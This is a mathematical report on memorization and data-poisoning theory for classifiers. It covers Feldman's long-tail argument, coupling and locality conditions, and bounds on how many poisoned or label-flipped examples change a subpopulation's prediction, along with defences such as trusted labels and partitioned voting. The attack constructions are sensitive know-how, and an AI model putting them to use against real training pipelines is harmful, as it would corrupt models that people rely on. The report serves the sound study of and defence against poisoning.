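Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, describes data as a mixture of $N$ subpopulations. Pictures labelled "bird", for instance, can be divided by species and by whether the bird is photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. Each new example comes from subpopulation $i$ with probability $q_i$, the subpopulation's frequency. No input can come from two subpopulations (their supports are disjoint), and all members of a subpopulation have the same label.

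In the model, each group's frequency is drawn at random from a fixed list, and the frequencies are then rescaled to add up to 1. The learner may therefore know that a few groups are common and many are rare, but it doesn't know which ones. A distribution is *long-tailed* if the rare groups together make up a substantial share of the data. The usual example is the Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common group has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 groups, the most common one supplies about 9% of all examples and the rarest about one in 570,000. Feldman cites image collections with detailed annotations as evidence that real subpopulations follow such a pattern, and adds that the groups need not match any human category.

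In a training set of $n$ examples from such a distribution, many groups appear exactly once. The single example may come from a group with a frequency near $1/n$, and then getting the group right is worth about $1/n$ in accuracy. It may also come from a group so rare that no member will ever turn up again. One example isn't enough to tell these cases apart, so the learner has to go by the average. A group with frequency $q$ fills $\ell$ given places in the training set, and no others, with probability $q^\ell (1-q)^{n-\ell}$. By Bayes' rule, the expected frequency of a group that appears $\ell$ times is

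$$\tau_\ell = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[q^{\ell+1}(1-q)^{n-\ell}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[q^{\ell}(1-q)^{n-\ell}\right]},$$

where the expectations are over the random frequency of a group.

### The cost of not fitting rare examples

Feldman first treats the simplest case, in which each subpopulation is a single input that can occur many times. Let $W_\ell$ be the number of groups that appear $\ell$ times in the training set and that the trained model still gets wrong. Let opt be the lowest expected error that any learner can reach. Then every learner satisfies

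$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{opt} + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\ell \ge 1} \tau_\ell\, W_\ell\Big].$$

The proof uses the fact that, in the model, labels carry no information about frequencies. A group that appears $\ell$ times in the training set therefore has expected frequency $\tau_\ell$ whatever its label, and misclassifying it adds $\tau_\ell$ to the expected error. For groups missing from the training set, no learner can do better than to guess the most likely label, so the best learner makes that guess and fits every group that does appear.

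For a Zipf distribution with 50,000 groups and 50,000 samples, $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, which is five times the frequency of the rarest group. About 17% of the samples are the only one from their group. If there are ten labels and a learner guesses at random on these samples, it gets nine in ten of them wrong, and its error exceeds the optimum by about $0.17 \times 0.47 \times 0.9$, or 7 percentage points. The optimal error is about 15%, because some groups never appear in training. With only two labels, the excess is about 4 points and the optimum is 8.5%. By the same formula, getting a group wrong adds about $1.1/n$ to the error if the group appears twice and $2/n$ if it appears three times (the present author's calculation).

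These increases in error come from groups with frequencies near $1/n$. Feldman also proves that if the distribution has no such groups, only much more common and much rarer ones, a learner can ignore every group that appears once with almost no increase in error.

Wrong labels reduce the penalty for not fitting a group's only example, but don't remove it. If that example's label is more likely to be right than any other label, by a margin $\kappa$ in probability, the penalty is $\kappa\tau_1$ instead of $\tau_1$. If 10% of labels are random, $\kappa$ is about 0.9, and the best strategy is still to fit every such example, including the mislabeled ones. In a group with many examples, the learner can detect a wrong label from the other labels. A learner that follows this strategy will also fit a poisoned example if it is the only one in its group.

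Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that theories of this kind mix up unusual examples with noise. A lobster against a cluttered background and a crab mislabelled as a lobster are both hard to fit, but a developer should keep the first and correct the second. The objection is fair as a guide to practice, but the learner in Feldman's model has no other example to compare with the one it is given. It would need outside information to tell an unusual example from a mislabelled one, such as a second annotator or a network already trained on other lobsters.

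Experiments, including Feldman and Zhang's removal of memorized examples, support the theorem's main prediction. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests this prediction more directly on a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few training images. An image model trained with a penalty that stops memorization failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 examples, while the larger classes sometimes improved. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory to inputs that combine several features, and proves that memorizing rare features can also help on new combinations of them.

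The theorem requires a model to fit rare labels, but this amounts to memorizing them only if the rest of the data doesn't already determine them. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) cites later work as a warning against applying the claim that memorization is necessary too broadly.

### Subpopulation coupling

Photographs and medical records almost never recur exactly, so fitting the training set has no value in itself for such data. Changing a trained model's answers on only the exact training inputs does not change its error on new inputs. Fitting an example matters only if the model's prediction on it is tied to its predictions on the rest of the example's group. Feldman formalized this idea as a condition on the learner.

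The condition uses *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over labels, it equals

$$\text{TV}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|.$$

If one model outputs "cat" with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.7, and both otherwise output "dog", the distance is 0.2. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no labels in common.

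A learner $A$ is *subpopulation-coupled* with parameters $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ if, for every training set $D$ and every training input $x$ from a group that appears exactly $\ell$ times in $D$,

$$\text{TV}\big(M(x),\, M(x')\big) \le 1 - \lambda_\ell.$$

Here $M = A(D)$ is the trained model and $x'$ is a random new member of the same group. The randomness in $M(x)$ comes from training, and the randomness in $M(x')$ comes from both training and the choice of $x'$. If $\lambda_1 = 1$, the prediction on a group's only example has the same distribution as the prediction on a random member. If $\lambda_1 = 0$, the condition does not restrict the predictions at all. The condition also places no restriction on groups missing from the training set.

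Coupling compares predictions on two inputs by a model trained on one dataset, whereas locally elastic stability compares models trained on two datasets by how they behave on one input.

With this definition, Feldman extends the theorem to any mixture. An unfitted group that appears $\ell$ times now adds $\lambda_\ell \tau_\ell$ to the error, and $W_\ell$ is now the sum, over all groups that appear $\ell$ times, of the fraction of each group's training examples that the model gets wrong.

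As stated, this version needs a small repair (the present author's analysis). Consider a learner that correctly labels every member of a group except the exact training input, where it flips a fair coin between two labels. The total variation distance is 1/2, so the learner is coupled with $\lambda_1 = 1/2$. The theorem implies a positive error on new inputs because the model mislabels the training input half the time, but the true error is zero because that exact input will never recur. The theorem holds if the coupling condition applies to each trained model separately, so that $M(x') = M(x)$ for at least a fraction $\lambda_\ell$ of the group. For deterministic learners, the two conditions are the same.

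### Where coupling holds

Nearest-neighbour learners are the easiest case. Suppose every member of a group is closer to all other members than to any outsider. With $k = 1$, a group's only training example is then the nearest neighbour of every other member, so the learner gives the whole group that example's label and $\lambda_1 = 1$. Feldman states that the other parameters are also 1. This holds if all of a group's training examples have the same label, as his model assumes, but poisoning breaks that assumption. If a group has one clean and one poisoned example, only the members closer to the poisoned one get the wrong label.

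Linear classifiers, with their single boundary, are a less obvious case. Scale every input to length 1 and let the boundary pass through the origin. The *margin* is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training input. Feldman considers learners that reach at least half of the largest possible margin, which ordinary gradient training can do. He proves that they are coupled if the inputs meet an independence condition with two parts:

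- Two inputs $x$ and $x'$ from the same group satisfy $x \cdot x' \ge \rho$, for some $\rho$ of at most 1/2.
- An input $x$ satisfies $|x \cdot v| \le \theta \|v\|$ for every weighted sum $v$ of inputs from other groups, where $\theta = \rho^2/(8\sqrt{n})$.

Members of a group must therefore point in roughly similar directions and be nearly orthogonal to every linear combination of points from the other groups. This condition must hold for the training inputs combined with one new member of each group that appears once in the training set. If it holds with probability at least $1 - \epsilon^2$, then with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$ over the training set, the learner is coupled with $\lambda_1 \ge 1 - \epsilon$.

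The proof first shows that a large margin exists. For any assignment of two labels to the groups, we can take one input from each group and add them up with a plus or minus sign according to the label. Because the groups are nearly at right angles, this sum separates them with a margin of at least $\rho/(2\sqrt{n})$. The learner's weight vector $w$, scaled to length 1, must reach half that margin.

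Suppose a group has a single training example $x$. The learner's $w$ is a weighted sum of training inputs, so $w = c\,x + v$, where $v$ comes entirely from other groups. The independence condition means that $v$ contributes almost nothing to the score $w \cdot x$, so $c$ must be large enough to provide the margin. For a new member $x'$ of the group, $c\,x$ contributes at least $c\rho$ to the score. With $\rho = 1/2$ and large $n$, $c\rho$ is about $3/(64\sqrt{n})$ and $v$ subtracts at most $2/(64\sqrt{n})$, so $x'$ ends up on the same side as $x$. The argument does not require the label of $x$ to be correct, so a mislabelled $x$ causes new members of its group to be misclassified in the same way.

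The condition is hard to satisfy. With $n = 50{,}000$ and $\rho = 1/2$, $\theta$ is about 0.00014. When the number of dimensions $d$ is at most $n$, the condition cannot be satisfied, because the other inputs then typically span the whole space and $v$ could be $x$ itself. In Feldman's example, where the groups are balls around randomly placed centres, it holds once $d$ is on the order of $n^2$, up to logarithmic factors. For 50,000 examples that means billions of dimensions, whereas the network that Shafahi and colleagues attacked had a 2,048-dimensional representation. Still, the theorem proves that coupling can come from geometry alone, without the learner being given the groups. Feldman expects, but does not prove, that neural networks show it too, because their last layer behaves partly like a linear classifier and partly like a nearest-neighbour rule.

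### From coupling to sensitivity

Coupling and memorization together make the predictions for a whole group depend on one training example. The following derivation is original to this report. Suppose a group has a single training example $(x, y)$, drawn at random from the group.

With the example in the training set, coupling guarantees that a random member $x'$ gets the label $y$ with at least the probability that $x$ does, minus $(1 - \lambda_1)$. Without the example, the model has no information about which member would have been chosen, so on average it treats $x$ and $x'$ alike. Subtracting the second case from the first turns the probabilities at $x$ into the example's memorization score and gives

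$$\text{average effect on the group} \;\ge\; \text{average memorization score} - (1 - \lambda_1).$$

If the score is 0.9 and $\lambda_1 = 0.95$, adding this one example raises the probability of its label across the group by at least 0.85.

Feldman's theorem explains why an accurate learner would be in this position. On the Zipf distribution above with ten equally likely labels, a learner whose memorization scores never exceed 1/2 gives a group's only example the right label with probability at most $0.1 + 0.5$, so it fails at least 40% of the time. This adds about $0.17 \times 0.47 \times 0.4$, or 3 percentage points, to its error. To avoid this added error, a learner must let a single example determine its group's label, and an attacker can supply such examples. A small uniform bound on how much one example can change any prediction would prevent the attack, but it would also cap the memorization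 scores and so bring back the added error.

### Local dependence

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* contains a stronger condition, designed for studying attacks. Jagielski and colleagues also use a mixture of $k$ subpopulations with disjoint supports and unknown frequencies, but they allow noisy labels. There are two labels, and each subpopulation has its own probability that a member has label 1. The learner receives the training set and a function $C$ that returns the subpopulation of any input. It chooses one label $f(i)$ for each subpopulation $i$ and predicts $f(C(x))$ at $x$.

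Such a learner is *locally dependent* if $f(i)$ depends only on the labels of the training examples from group $i$. Clean data from other groups can't correct the prediction, however much of it there is, which makes the condition useful for proving that attacks succeed.

It is also a strong idealization, because the learner is given the groups and the definition requires it to give each group a single label. In Feldman's results, coupling arises even though the learner doesn't know the groups. The five-nearest-neighbour classifier from the earlier example doesn't meet the single-label requirement once the attack begins, because members of the cluster then get different labels.

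### Networks that give each cluster one label

Jagielski and colleagues support their idealization with a theorem about neural networks. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, study data that falls into $K$ tight clusters, each with one true label. The labels are numbers between $-1$ and $1$, and any two different labels are at least $g$ apart. An adversary may change up to a fraction $g/8$ of the labels in each cluster. If a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer is trained by gradient descent for a suitable, fairly small number of steps, then with high probability it predicts the true label for every input in every cluster, including the training examples whose labels were changed.

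The network corrects errors shared by a whole cluster before it fits isolated wrong labels. Inputs in the same cluster have similar gradients, so a weight change that helps one usually helps them all, and their shared errors shrink within a few steps. To fit one wrong label among correct ones, the network must separate nearly identical inputs, which requires moving the weights much farther from their starting values. If training continues, a wide enough network eventually fits every wrong label.

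With the two labels $-1$ and $1$, $g$ is 2 and the theorem allows a quarter of each cluster to have wrong labels, a poisoning rate of one poisoned example for every three clean ones. With ten evenly spaced labels, the limit falls to about 3% of each cluster. Experiments suggest that networks tolerate more than this. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak assigned random labels to half of the training images, and a network that stopped early still gave nearly all of them their true label. But the random labels were spread over ten digits, so the true label remained by far the most common, whereas an attacker would give all the poisoned examples the same wrong label.

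Jagielski and colleagues describe both these networks and Feldman's learners as locally dependent, which is a stronger claim than the theorems support. The network theorem shows that each cluster gets its majority label if that majority is large enough. It doesn't cover clusters in which 30% or 60% of the labels are poisoned, where labels from other clusters might affect the prediction. It also assumes that all clusters have roughly the same number of examples, which excludes a long tail. Feldman's theorem on linear classifiers covers only groups with a single training example.

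The two results also differ on whether the learner fits a wrong label. An early-stopped network does not fit a wrong label in a large cluster, because the correct labels around it outweigh it. When a group has only one example, no other labels outweigh a wrong one, and an accurate learner has to fit it.

### The δ-local learner

Complete local dependence is all or nothing, while real models probably depend on a group's own labels to varying degrees. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, proposed a condition with a dial. A learner is *δ-local* if, for every training set and every training input $x$,

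$$\text{TV}\big(M(x),\, M(x')\big) \le \delta,$$

where $x'$ is again a random member of the same group. This is Feldman's coupling with every $\lambda_\ell$ equal to $1 - \delta$. Gupta and colleagues suggest that larger models have a smaller $\delta$ and are therefore easier to poison. They also state that $\delta = 0$ recovers the local dependence of Jagielski and colleagues.

Under the definitions, that last statement is true in only one direction (this comparison is the present author's analysis). A locally dependent learner gives every member of a group the same label, so its $\delta$ is 0. The converse does not hold for a few simple learners.

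A learner that predicts 0 for every input, whatever the training data, has $\delta = 0$ because its predictions never differ. It is also trivially locally dependent, since its predictions for a group depend on no labels. No attacker can change its predictions, so neither condition is enough to make a learner vulnerable.

A learner that gives every group the most common label in the whole training set also has $\delta = 0$, but its prediction for each group depends on the labels in all the others, so it isn't locally dependent. Suppose the training set has 6,000 examples with label 0 and 4,000 with label 1. To change the prediction for a group of 20, an attacker needs more than 2,000 poisoned examples, and the attack would also change the prediction for every other group. If the learner instead took a majority vote within each group, 21 poisoned examples would be enough and no other group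 would change.

A learner that labels each input with a separate fair coin flip also has $\delta = 0$, because all its predictions have the same distribution. But members of the same group can get different labels, and the training data has no effect on those labels.

| Learner | $\delta = 0$ | Locally dependent | Attacker can flip most of one group alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
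| Coin flip for each input | Yes | No | No |
| Majority label of the whole training set | Yes | No | No |
| Majority label within each group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Five nearest neighbours, separated clusters | No | No | Yes |

The last row, which is the earlier worked example, shows that neither condition is necessary for an attack.

The missing condition is one that links a group's prediction to its own labels. In proving their attack theorem, Gupta and colleagues assume that the learner minimizes the 0–1 loss on the training set, and they infer that it predicts the majority label in each group. This inference is valid only if the learner can choose its prediction for each group separately. In that case, the total number of training errors is a sum with one term per group, and the learner minimizes the sum by minimizing each term.

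The step fails if the learner cannot choose each group's prediction independently. For example, a learner that must give all inputs the same answer minimizes the 0–1 loss by predicting the most common label overall. A slightly more realistic case is a classifier with a single threshold on a line. Place three tight groups along the line, with 10, 5 and 10 training examples, and give the outer groups label 0 and the middle one label 1. No threshold can separate the middle group from both of its neighbours, so the best choice is to predict 0 everywhere and make five errors. If the group on the right had label 1 instead, the best threshold would lie between the left and middle groups, and the middle group's prediction would change to 1 even though its own labels had stayed the same.

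The claim that $\delta = 0$ gives local dependence therefore needs the further assumption that the learner minimizes the error within each group and breaks ties without using data from other groups. A measured $\delta$ close to 0 would not by itself show that a model is easy to poison. An experimenter would also have to change labels inside a group and check whether the model's predictions on that group change to match, then change labels elsewhere and check whether those predictions stay the same.

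## How few poisoned examples suffice

When a learner labels a group by a vote among the group's own training examples, an attacker can win the vote by adding enough mislabelled examples. Jagielski and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem and present it as proof that no defence can protect certain learners. The number of examples the attacker needs depends on the size of the targeted group, not on how much clean data the other groups supply.

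### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers data with two possible labels and $k$ groups, and it allows noisy labels. The learner is locally dependent and minimizes the 0–1 loss. Let $q$ be the frequency of the rarest group. (Jagielski and colleagues write $\alpha$ for it, the letter they also use for the poisoning rate.) The theorem has two parts:

- For every training set of $n$ examples, there is an attack with at most $n/k$ poisoned examples after which every such learner returns the same classifier as before with probability below 1/2.
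- With probability at least $1 - e^{-qn/2}$ over the draw of the training set, an attack with fewer than $2qn$ examples is enough.

Both parts use the same attack. The attacker finds the group with the fewest training examples, copies every example in it, reverses the labels of the copies and adds them to the training set. The $n$ training examples are split among $k$ groups, so the smallest group has at most $n/k$ examples, and the attack adds at most that many. Because the learner is locally dependent, only examples in the group affect its label for the group, and because it minimizes the 0–1 loss, it picks the label that most of those examples have. According to the proof, the copies are enough to reverse this majority, so the learner's label for the group changes.

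When groups differ in size, $n/k$ can be far higher than the number of poisoned examples needed. The number of training examples from the rarest group is a sum of $n$ independent yes-or-no draws, with mean $qn$. A Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that such a sum far exceeds its mean, shows that this number is rarely above $2qn$. In the paper's example, $n = 1{,}000$, $k = 5$ and $q = 0.01$, so the rarest group has 10 training examples on average. The first part of the theorem allows for 200 poisoned examples, while the second part needs 20, with a stated probability of 99.3%.

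### Ties and the Chernoff bound

Adding a flipped copy of every example leaves each group in an exact tie, because each copy cancels its original, so the copies don't reverse the majority. For example, if a group has 17 examples with label 1 and 3 with label 0, the copies add 17 zeros and 3 ones, which makes 20 of each. Both labels then give the same 0–1 loss. A learner that breaks ties at random keeps its old label with probability exactly 1/2, and one that resolves every tie in favour of 1 keeps its answer of 1.

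The attacker can fix this by adding only the minority label. In the same group, 15 added zeros make the count 18 to 17. In general, a group with $a$ majority labels and $b$ minority labels flips after $a - b + 1$ additions. If $b$ is at least 1, this is less than the size of the group, so the bound of $n/k$ still holds. If all $m$ labels in the group agree, the attacker needs $m + 1$ examples. A bound of $n/k + 1$, or 201 in the example, therefore covers every case.

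The corrected attack also covers groups with no training examples, for which the original attack adds no examples. The learner gives such a group a default label, but a single example with the other label wins the vote. With 50,000 groups and 50,000 training examples from a Zipf distribution, many groups are missing from the training set, and an attacker could change the label of any of them this way.

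Flipping the prediction for a noisy group takes fewer poisoned examples but also does less damage. If 85% of a group's members truly have label 1, changing the prediction from 1 to 0 raises the error rate from 15% to 85%, a target damage of 0.7. The attack adds 15 examples, for a poisoning rate of 15/20, or 0.75. For a learner of this kind, the required poisoning rate and the target damage are always roughly equal.

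The tied training set looks the same whether the original labels or the flipped ones are true, so a learner with no other information about the group must respond the same way in both cases. In at least one of them, it is wrong with probability 1/2 or more. This holds whether or not the learner takes a vote, and even if it filters its data first. A filter could delete pairs of identical inputs with opposite labels, but that would leave no data on the group.

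The second part of the theorem has a smaller problem. For a sum $X$ of independent yes-or-no draws with mean $\mu$, the standard Chernoff bound is

$$\Pr[X > (1+t)\mu] \le \exp\left(-\frac{t^2 \mu}{2 + t}\right).$$

The proof has $2t$ in the denominator where the standard bound has $2 + t$, so with $t = 1$ it gives $e^{-qn/2}$ instead of $e^{-qn/3}$. The stronger bound is false for some large groups. For example, if a group makes up a tiny share of a huge training set and has 100 expected examples, the chance of more than 200 is about $5 \times 10^{-19}$, while the paper's formula gives $2 \times 10^{-22}$. This difference is too small to matter in practice. In the example with 1,000 training examples, the standard bound lowers the guaranteed probability from 99.3% to 96.4%, though the exact probability that the group has at most 20 examples is about 99.85%. With both corrections, the theorem's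 conclusion still holds, and 21 poisoned examples are enough with at least 96.4% probability.

### Flipping labels instead of adding examples

Gupta and colleagues prove a similar theorem for an attacker who changes the labels of existing examples. They state that, for a $\delta$-local learner with $\delta = 0$ that minimizes the 0–1 loss and any group with frequency $q_i$, flipping $2q_i n$ labels causes misclassification with probability at least $1 - e^{-9q_i n/5}$. The learner must choose the group's majority label, so the attacker needs to flip more than half of the group's labels. By the Chernoff bound with $t = 3$, the group rarely has more than $4q_i n$ examples, and half of that is $2q_i n$.

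The figure of $2q_i n$ is oddly large, since a group with frequency $q_i$ has only about $q_i n$ training examples, and the attacker usually can't flip more labels than that. If all the group's labels agree, flipping just over half of them is enough to change the majority. If they don't, the attacker must choose which labels to flip. In the group with 17 ones and 3 zeros, flipping 8 ones and all 3 zeros changes more than half of the labels but leaves a majority of 12 ones. Flipping only the 8 ones leaves 9 ones and 11 zeros.

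| Labels in a group of 20 | Additions needed | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 0 | 21 | 11 |
| 17 to 3 | 15 | 8 |
| 12 to 8 | 5 | 3 |

Flipping a label removes a vote from one side and adds one to the other, so it changes the vote margin as much as adding two examples, but it requires more access to the data.

Gupta and colleagues prove the theorem only for $\delta = 0$, and they assume that the learner can choose each group's label separately. For small positive $\delta$, they argue informally that predictions still depend heavily on the group. If the learner is deterministic, a short argument makes part of this claim rigorous. When $\delta$ is below 1/2, the definition requires the model to give each training input the same label that it gives to more than half of the input's group, so all training inputs in the group get one label. A learner that can choose this label separately for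 each group minimizes its training errors by choosing the majority label. An attacker who reverses the majority then changes the prediction for at least a fraction $1 - 2\delta$ of the group, since up to a fraction $\delta$ may already have had the new label and up to another $\delta$ may keep the old one.

This argument fails for learners whose training is random, because the definition compares probabilities over many training runs rather than the predictions of a single model. It is also hard to apply to large networks, which often fit nearly every training label, including wrong ones. A model that fits every training label gives the clean and poisoned members of a group different labels. No single distribution of predictions for the group can be close to both, so $\delta$ must be at least 1/2. Large networks may well be easier to poison than small ones, as Gupta and colleagues suggest,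 but a small $\delta$ is unlikely to be the reason.

### What the theorem leaves open

Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that real learners often use data from outside the group, and note that no group in their experiments fell to 0% accuracy even with two poisoned examples for every clean one. Suppose a learner gives each group 50 extra votes for the label that is most common among similar groups. If that label is correct and the group has 20 clean examples, an attacker needs 71 poisoned examples instead of 21. But the extra votes make the learner worse on rare groups whose true label differs from that of similar groups, because it needs at least 51 clean examples to get such a group right.

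Trusted labels are another defense. If a developer has a few examples from the group that are known to be labeled correctly, the learner can ignore the group's other labels, including the poisoned ones. Jagielski and colleagues suggest a carefully annotated validation set, but it has to contain the groups that an attacker might choose. A random sample of 1,000 trusted examples will include about ten from a group with frequency 0.01, but there is about a 90% chance that it will include none from a group with frequency 0.0001. The developer must therefore know in advance which rare groups to collect.

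Human reviewers can also often tell the original labels from the flipped ones, for example by seeing that a photograph labelled "cat" shows a dog. But random checks are unlikely to be enough. If 21 of a million training examples are poisoned, a reviewer who checks 1,000 examples at random has about a 2% chance of finding a poisoned one. A reviewer who checks the data group by group has a much better chance, because most of the attacked group's labels would be wrong.

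For learners that don't vote within groups, computing the size of the smallest attack can be hard. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) look for the fewest training labels an attacker must flip so that some linear classifier fits all the resulting labels and also gives a chosen test input the attacker's label. They prove that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The proof turns a network into a training set in which the smallest attack corresponds to the smallest set of nodes that touches every link. On real data, they compute upper and lower bounds instead. In a collection of thousands of handwritten digits, they found a "0" that a linear classifier could label "4" after two flips. Their definition requires only that such a classifier exist,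 so the victim's training procedure might still choose a different one.

### When the attacker knows the test point

A model called *instance-targeted poisoning* gives limits that apply to every learner. The attacker sees the training set and one test example, then replaces up to a fraction $\eta$ of the training examples to make the learner wrong on that test example. The learner's error in this model is the probability, over random training sets and test examples, that the attacker can succeed.

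Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody proved in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) that learning remains possible in this model if $\eta$ goes to zero as the training set grows. For example, an attacker limited to $\sqrt{n}$ examples controls 1% of a training set of 10,000 but only 0.1% of a training set of a million. This is reassuring if the attacker can supply only a limited number of examples, but an attacker who controls a fixed share of the sources supplies more poison as the dataset grows, so $\eta$ does not shrink.

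In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke and colleagues work out the best possible error for a fixed $\eta$. This error depends on how flexible the learner's set of possible classifiers is, as measured by its *VC dimension* $d$, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. The set *shatters* a collection of inputs if it contains a classifier for every way of assigning two labels to them, and $d$ is the size of the largest collection it shatters. Linear classifiers in the plane can produce all eight labellings of three points that don't lie on a line, but they can't produce all 16 labellings of any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. If a learner gives one label to each of $k$ groups and can choose the labels independently, the VC dimension is $k$, because it can shatter a collection with one input from each group but not one with two inputs from the same group.

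Hanneke and colleagues first assume that some classifier in the set makes no errors on clean data. The best achievable error under attack is then within a constant factor of $d\eta$ and doesn't fall as the training set grows.

A learner can reach this rate by dividing the training set into about $7\eta n$ pieces of at least $1/(7\eta)$ examples each, training a model on each piece, and letting the models vote. An attacker who replaces $\eta n$ examples can affect at most a sixth of the models. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error of a model trained on one clean piece. By Markov's inequality, the probability that at least a sixth of the clean models are wrong on a random test point is at most $6\varepsilon$. When fewer than a sixth are wrong, fewer than a third are wrong after the attack, so the vote is still correct. A known algorithm trained on $s$ examples has error at most $d/(s+1)$,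 so $\varepsilon \le 7\eta d$ and the error under attack is at most $42\eta d$. Methods that certify single predictions use the same kind of vote.

To show that no learner can do much better, Hanneke and colleagues use one very common input and $d - 1$ rare ones, each with frequency $\eta/2$ and a random label. A rare input appears about $\eta n/2$ times in the training set, which is few enough for the attacker to relabel every copy. Its true label cannot be inferred from the labels of the other inputs. Every learner therefore has an error of at least $\eta d/32$, as long as this is no more than 1%. With $\eta = 0.0001$ and $d = 10$, the best guaranteed error is between 0.003% and 4.2%. The two bounds grow at the same rate with $d$ and $\eta$, but the upper bound is more than 1,300 times the lower one.

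The rare inputs play the same role here as the small groups in Jagielski and colleagues' theorem, and the construction shows why it matters that the attacker knows the test point. With a million training examples and $\eta = 0.0001$, the attacker can change 100 examples. Suppose there are 1,000 rare inputs, each with about 50 training examples, and together they make up 5% of the test data. If the learner takes a vote for each input, 100 changes are enough to corrupt any one rare input, so an attacker who knows the test point can cause an error rate of about 5%. An attacker who must choose the poison in advance can corrupt only a handful of the 1,000 inputs, which raises the error by well under 0.1 percentage points.

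A subpopulation attacker knows the target group but not the exact test point. If the learner gives every group a single label, knowing the group is enough, because the same poisoned examples change the prediction for every member.

### Noisy labels and random choices

Noisy labels give an attacker more power. Suppose there is only one input, and a fair coin toss decides its label. The best possible error without poisoning is 50%. If a learner takes a majority vote over 10,000 recorded tosses, between 4,900 and 5,100 of them will be heads about 95% of the time. An attacker who knows the next toss can then change about 100 of the records, or 1%, to give the opposite side the majority, so the learner is wrong about 95% of the time. Hanneke and colleagues show that every deterministic learner has a weakness of this kind.

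*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* shows that a learner can avoid much of the problem by making random choices. In the coin example, the learner can take the majority of about $1/\eta$ randomly chosen tosses. With $\eta = 0.01$, it uses 100 tosses, and about one of them is poisoned. The number of heads among 100 fair tosses typically varies by about five, so one changed toss rarely decides the outcome. The attacker can raise the error above its clean optimum by only a constant times $\sqrt{\eta}$.

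For a general set of classifiers, the learner picks a classifier $h$ at random, with probability proportional to $e^{-tL(h)}$, where $L(h)$ is its error on the training data and $t$ sets how strongly the learner favours accurate classifiers. Replacing a small fraction of the data changes these probabilities only slightly. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the best achievable excess error is about $\sqrt{d\eta}$, up to logarithmic factors. If $d\eta = 0.0001$, this is on the order of 0.01, a hundred times the rate for noise-free data. They also show that a suitably designed learner keeps the same guarantee even if the attacker sees its random numbers before choosing the poison.

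The lower bound of Chornomaz and colleagues replaces the single coin with $d$ coins, each with its own probability of heads. Each coin supplies only $1/d$ of the data, so an attacker who concentrates on one coin can corrupt a fraction of about $d\eta$ of its tosses. If the learner predicts each coin from its own tosses alone, the result for one coin gives an excess error of order $\sqrt{d\eta}$. This step assumes local dependence, but a learner might instead find a pattern across coins. To extend the bound to every learner, they draw each coin's probability of heads independently at random, so that the other coins carry no information about the target. Local dependence can therefore affect any algorithm, because even a learner that examines all the data must rely on a group's own examples when other groups reveal nothing about its label.

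### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The results so far describe average error over test points. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) ask how many poisoned examples it takes to change the prediction on one input. Let $s$ be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner predicts the input's most likely label with at least a fixed probability, such as 90%. They conjecture that, for a training set of $n$ examples, an attacker who adds or removes on the order of $n/s$ examples can make any learner no more accurate than a random guess on that input. A prediction that takes 100 examples to learn could then withstand poisoning of roughly 1% of the training set, and one that takes 10,000 only 0.01%.

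The intuition is that if $n/s$ of the $n$ training examples are poisoned, a random sample of $s$ examples contains one poisoned example on average, so a learner may not get enough clean data. The conjecture excludes learners that have the answer built in. In the cases that Wang and colleagues study, swapping two labels in the training data must swap the same two labels in the learner's predictions.

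Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture in two simple cases. In *instance memorization*, a fixed number of inputs are equally common, and the label of one reveals nothing about the labels of the others. With 1,000 inputs, a learner needs on the order of 1,000 examples for a good chance of seeing the one it must predict, and an attacker needs to poison on the order of 1/1,000 of the training set. In *bijection uncovering*, the learner can already sort the inputs into $k$ clusters and only has to work out which of $k$ labels belongs to each. It needs on the order of $k$ examples, and poisoning about $1/k$ of the data defeats it. They also report the same scaling for classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions.

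The group theorem fits this pattern. A locally dependent learner needs at least one example from a group to learn its label, which takes about $1/q$ random examples if the group has frequency $q$. With $s = 1/q$, the conjecture predicts that an attack needs about $qn$ examples. The attacker has to outvote the clean examples in the group, and their expected number is also $qn$. In Jagielski and colleagues' example, $q = 0.01$, so 100 random examples have a 63% chance of including a member of the group. The conjecture predicts an attack of about $1{,}000/100 = 10$ examples, and outvoting ten clean examples takes 11. Instance memorization is the special case in which every group consists of a single input.

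Hanneke and colleagues' voting method, by contrast, guarantees a limit on the damage from poisoning. It divides the data into pieces of $s$ examples. If a learner reaches an average error of $\varepsilon$ from $s$ clean examples, the method keeps the error below $6\varepsilon$ even when an attacker replaces about $n/(7s)$ examples. If the conjecture is right, such voting schemes are within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

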